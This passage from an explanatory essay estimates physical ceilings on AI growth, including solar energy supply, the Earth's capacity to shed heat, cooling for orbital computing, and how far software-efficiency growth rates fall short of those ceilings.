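The next step assumes that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. The economy uses about 20,000 gigawatts in all forms, so this would be 60 million gigawatts, around half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This is physically reasonable as an upper limit, but reaching it would require covering much of the planet in solar panels. The last 9 orders of magnitude would require collectors around the Sun.

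### Heat on a planetary scale

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's ability to shed this heat will become AI's main limit within decades. They don't give a figure for that limit, but basic physics allows a rough estimate.

The Earth absorbs about 120 million gigawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. This radiation rises with the fourth power of the Earth's temperature, so warming it by one degree takes about 1.6% more heat, or 1.9 million gigawatts, before counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming. That 1.9 million gigawatts is more than 60,000 times the 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If AI's power use grew 1.8-fold every year, it would reach 1.9 million gigawatts in about 19 years.

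The calculation supports the word "decades", but only if factories, power grids and investors can all sustain the required growth. Solar and wind power also add much less heat than fossil fuels and nuclear power, because they mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Zhu and Zhu suggest eventually moving computation into orbit, where chips can lose heat only by radiation. A flat panel at room temperature radiates about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt site would need more than a square kilometre of panels for cooling.

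### Why high ceilings say little about this decade

A ceiling limits total progress but does not determine how fast it happens. Software would reach a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude in 12 years at Ho's tenfold yearly rate, in 25 years at threefold a year, and in more than a century at the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates for learning algorithms alone. Over the next four years, these rates would bring gains of 10,000-fold, 81-fold and about threefold. All three gains are far below the ceiling, so they would be the same if it were 9 or 15 orders of magnitude.

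Forethought acknowledges that progress could also slow long before it reaches a physical limit. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If doubling software efficiency once takes a year of work and each further doubling takes twice as much work as the last, ten doublings take 1,023 years of work at the original pace and cover only 3 of the 12 orders of magnitude. More AI researchers could shorten that time, but with a fixed supply of chips, the number that could run and the experiments they could do would depend on how quickly the software improved.
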